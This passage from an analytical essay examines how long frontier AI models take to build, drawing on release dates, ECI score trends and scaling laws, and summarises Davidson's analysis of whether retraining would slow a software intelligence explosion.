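Even a large gain every seven weeks would not show that a model takes seven weeks to build, because developers overlap their projects. If a developer releases models at a steady pace,

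$$\text{models in progress} = \frac{\text{time to build one}}{\text{time between releases}}$$

A developer with the 27-week schedule could release a model every seven weeks by keeping about four in progress. If each model took a year, it could keep the same pace with seven or eight in progress. We can't tell these cases apart from release dates alone.

Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 models that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released between January and 18 November 2026. OpenAI released 14 of them, an average of one every 23 days. If each had been a separate 27-week build, it would have had about eight in progress at a time. The true number is probably much lower, since companies often release several versions of one model. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models*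 (2026).

Fable 5.2 has a knowledge cutoff in June, but Anthropic released it on 9 November, at least 19 weeks later and about ten weeks after Fable 5.1. The 19-week gap doesn't show when the build began, because Anthropic may have collected the data long before training on it, or added the June data to a base model it already had.

Developers may also finish a model some time before they release it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026) reported on 2 November, from a leaked billing record, that GPT-6.2 Astra already made up about a fifth of one account's use of Astra models. OpenAI released it 15 days later. Denain and Wu allowed for a longer lag by matching each period's research spending to the models released one quarter later, because a company spends the money several months before release.

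### How the margin sets the answer

The size of the gain matters more than the gap between releases. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. A fit that starts in April 2024 gives about 15 points a year. At 15 points a year, a 5-point gain takes about four months and a 10-point gain takes about eight. At 14 points a year, the 5-point gain takes about 9 days longer and the 10-point gain about 17 days longer.

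OpenAI's releases after GPT-5 followed this trend closely. The scores in the next table come from the same Epoch page, except GPT-6 Astra's, which comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| Required gain over GPT-5 | First OpenAI model to reach it | Actual gain | Time since GPT-5 | Time at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | GPT-5 Pro | 0.3 points | 61 days | – |
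| 5 points | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.1 points | 126 days | 130 days |
| 10 points | GPT-5.5 Pro | 11.7 points | 259 days | 261 days |
| 15 points | GPT-6 Astra | 16 points | 392 days | 391 days |

The close match is partly circular, because Epoch fitted the trend to leading models and most of those were OpenAI's. It also depends on GPT-5.2 Pro clearing the five-point margin by less than a tenth of a point, when the 90% interval for its score runs from 153.0 to 157.2. If GPT-5.2 Pro had scored half a point lower, the first model to qualify would have been GPT-5.3 Codex, eight weeks later.

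Other developers took between four and eight months to gain at least five points. Anthropic went from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 in 217 days, then to Opus 4.6 in 129 days and to Fable 5 in 124. Google released Gemini 3 Pro 232 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the end of July 2026, more than eight months later, no Google model in Epoch's table had beaten Gemini 3 Pro by five points.

These comparisons use a fixed baseline model, chosen at the outset. If a developer instead compares each release with its latest model, frequent small updates can keep any release from reaching the margin. GPT-5.2 Pro was 5.1 points above GPT-5 but only 4.8 above GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI had released in between.

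To choose a margin, a forecaster can convert ECI points into test scores using the curves Epoch AI publishes for each benchmark. With a hypothetical steepness of 0.2 per point, a five-point gain would raise a model's score from 50% to 73%. On a benchmark a quarter as steep, the same gain would raise it only to 56%.

Neither the growth rate nor the release interval is enough to confirm how long a build takes. The trend rises about 7 points in 27 weeks, which fits the 27-week schedule if each build adds about 7 points. It fits equally well with 54-week builds that add about 15 points each.

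### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

If only whole-number versions count, OpenAI took almost 13 months to replace GPT-5 with GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap". But Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model in the world'* notes that the previous family, GPT-5.6, had come out just under two months earlier. A version number reflects a company's marketing as well as its progress, so it is a poor substitute for a margin of improvement.

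Growth rates measured over short intervals are also erratic. Lee puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 and Astra at 166, a gain of 4 points in 56 days, or 26 points a year. But between April and July, OpenAI's score fell by about half a point as it went from GPT-5.5 Pro to GPT-5.6 Sol. The 14-point trend averages over such variation.

Whether a model counts as a successor can also depend on the subject. Lee gives Astra 170 on an index of mathematics benchmarks but 164 on one for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

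#### Releases since October

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, the frontier would rise by about 3 points in that time. A successor five points better than GPT-6 Astra would need to score at least 171 on Lee's scale. OpenAI claims a gain of 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026). Those are percentage points on one test that OpenAI chose, so they don't correspond to ECI points.

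Anthropic's new model, Fable 5.2, gained more on a single test. It scored 69.9% on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1 ten weeks earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It also overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Carbon had led the index for weeks at most.

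Even the date of a release can be uncertain. TecAdmin gives 10 November for Gemini 4 Carbon, but 凤凰网 had already described it as the new leader on 2 November. An error of more than a week is serious when the intervals last only about seven weeks.

Epoch tested six models on real tasks from its own work, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, which lead the ECI. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). If a developer had defined its successor as the first model to meet that standard, the development time would not have ended with the release of either of the two leading models.

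### Could retraining block rapid self-improvement?

The past trend might not hold if AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. One objection to this scenario is that developers have to train new models from scratch, which takes months. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) treats training time and expensive experiments as two possible bottlenecks and suggests ways around both.

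Tom Davidson looked at retraining more closely in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presents as a rough note. He asks how many times software efficiency must double before software progress becomes twice as fast. His median estimate, once AI does all the research, is about five doublings, but the true number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

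Retraining adds a second step to each cycle, and this step also has to take half as long for the whole cycle to become twice as fast. The developer can halve training time by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model with half the compute, rather than a better model with the same compute. The cycle therefore needs six doublings instead of five to become twice as fast.

A short calculation shows what this does to the total time. If the first doubling takes $t_1$ and the pace doubles after every $n$ doublings, each doubling takes $2^{-1/n}$ times as long as the one before. All the doublings together take

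$$t_1\left(1 + 2^{-1/n} + 2^{-2/n} + \dots\right) = \frac{t_1}{1-2^{-1/n}}$$

The infinitely many doublings take a finite total time because each one is shorter than the last. If the first doubling takes one month, the total is 7.7 months for $n = 5$ and 9.2 months for $n = 6$. The second total is 19% longer, in line with Davidson's estimate of about 20%. In a very aggressive scenario, where $n$ rises from 1 to 2, the total grows by 71%.

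#### Davidson's simulation

Davidson also built a simple simulation that starts just after a developer has trained an AI system that can do all AI research. The training run used $10^{29}$ FLOP and took 100 days. Algorithms then double in efficiency about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as when he wrote. The developer uses half of the training compute for research and half to keep training the model. In the version without retraining, all the compute goes to research, and every improvement takes effect immediately.

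The next table gives the months until capabilities become infinite in the simulation. Real systems would reach some limit first.

| Doublings before research is twice as fast | Without retraining | With retraining, first run of 30 days | With retraining, first run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | Not given | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

With a 100-day run, retraining makes the process three to four times as long, far more than the 20% increase from the theoretical argument. Davidson attributes the difference to the simulation's assumption that full automation arrives while runs still take about three months, whereas the theoretical argument assumes runs have already become shorter as research sped up. If automation arrives gradually, the smaller delay is more realistic.

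He concludes that retraining wouldn't stop progress from accelerating, but that an intelligence explosion in under 10 months is unlikely unless training runs get much shorter first or developers find large gains that don't need retraining. The exact months deserve little weight because the note's figures are inconsistent. After 200 days, for example, effective training compute is 13 times its starting level in the note's table but 100 times in its text.

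#### Objections in both directions

The simulation may make retraining look too easy. Each day's training adds to the compute already used to train the model, so the first 100 days still count. A developer that changed the architecture might have to start again. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil has made a version of the simulation with training from scratch.

Davidson also assumes that the developer can halve the length of training by spreading it over more chips, and warns that retraining could slow progress much more if the developer can't. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's work on data movement suggests that the length of the shortest efficient run grows with the square root of its compute, if the batch size and number of layers stay the same. A developer already at that limit would have to cut compute to a quarter, which takes two doublings of efficiency, to halve the training time. The cycle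 would then need seven doublings instead of six, and retraining would make the total above 37% longer instead of 19%.

Some waits might not shrink at all. The simulation includes only research and training, and leaves out slow RL tasks, hardware failures and safety tests. If every generation needed seven weeks of RL and tests, generations would be at least seven weeks apart, even if research and pretraining were instant. The developer could make fewer generations with larger improvements, but it would then do more of its research with older models.

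Other simplifications make retraining look like a bigger delay than it is. In his theoretical argument, Davidson treats research and training as separate steps, but researchers can keep working while a model trains. He also leaves out better post-training and improvements that let a model run more cheaply. A developer can apply these to an existing model without repeating pretraining, which the quickest route to a successor also avoids.

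Beam's pretraining took 22 days, less than the 30 days in the more favourable version of the simulation. But it used about 30,000 times less compute than Davidson's $10^{29}$ FLOP run, so it doesn't show that a developer could train a system of that size in a month.

### Why scaling laws give no duration

Davidson had to assume the 100 days, because no scaling law could have supplied them. A scaling law relates a model's loss to the compute used to train it. The compute is the cluster's speed multiplied by the time it runs, so the law that Reflection fitted to Beam's test models can also take the form

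$$L = a\,(\text{FLOP per day} \times \text{days})^b + c$$

The scaling law predicts loss from total compute, regardless of how long the run takes. The example run of $10^{27}$ FLOP takes 145 days on 200,000 chips and would take 290 on 100,000, but the predicted loss is the same. It is also the same for a cluster that loses half its time to failures but eventually finishes. Reflection could therefore predict Beam's loss over four orders of magnitude in compute without predicting how long any run would take.

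To get a date from a scaling law, a forecaster must also assume how fast compute grows. If $b = -0.1$, as in the earlier made-up example, halving the part of the loss that compute can reduce requires $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as much compute.

| Assumption, with every run lasting the same time | Wait until such a run is possible |
|---|---|
| The cluster never grows | No date, unless the run lasts 1,024 times as long |
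| Computing power grows fourfold a year | 5 years |
| The same, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year | 2.8 years |

All three rows use the same scaling law. The third row also includes the effect of better algorithms, which the law doesn't cover because it describes one training recipe and a better algorithm changes the curve.

The S-shaped curves for RL have the same limitation. They relate a model's score to compute, so a rollout that waits eight hours for a laboratory result counts the same as one that uses equal compute and finishes in minutes. Two RL runs could follow the same curve and differ in length by months.

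El Badil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's training curves and proposed loss as a common yardstick for pacing AI development. If companies measured loss on the same data, outsiders could compare their progress. To estimate when a company would reach the next level, outsiders would still need to know its computing power and plans.

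The ECI trend does include calendar time, because it measures what companies achieved each year with their chips, algorithms and staff. It can change when any of these changes, even if the scaling laws stay the same. In Epoch AI's data, for example, the best models that don't reason at length gained about 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025, whereas the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared.
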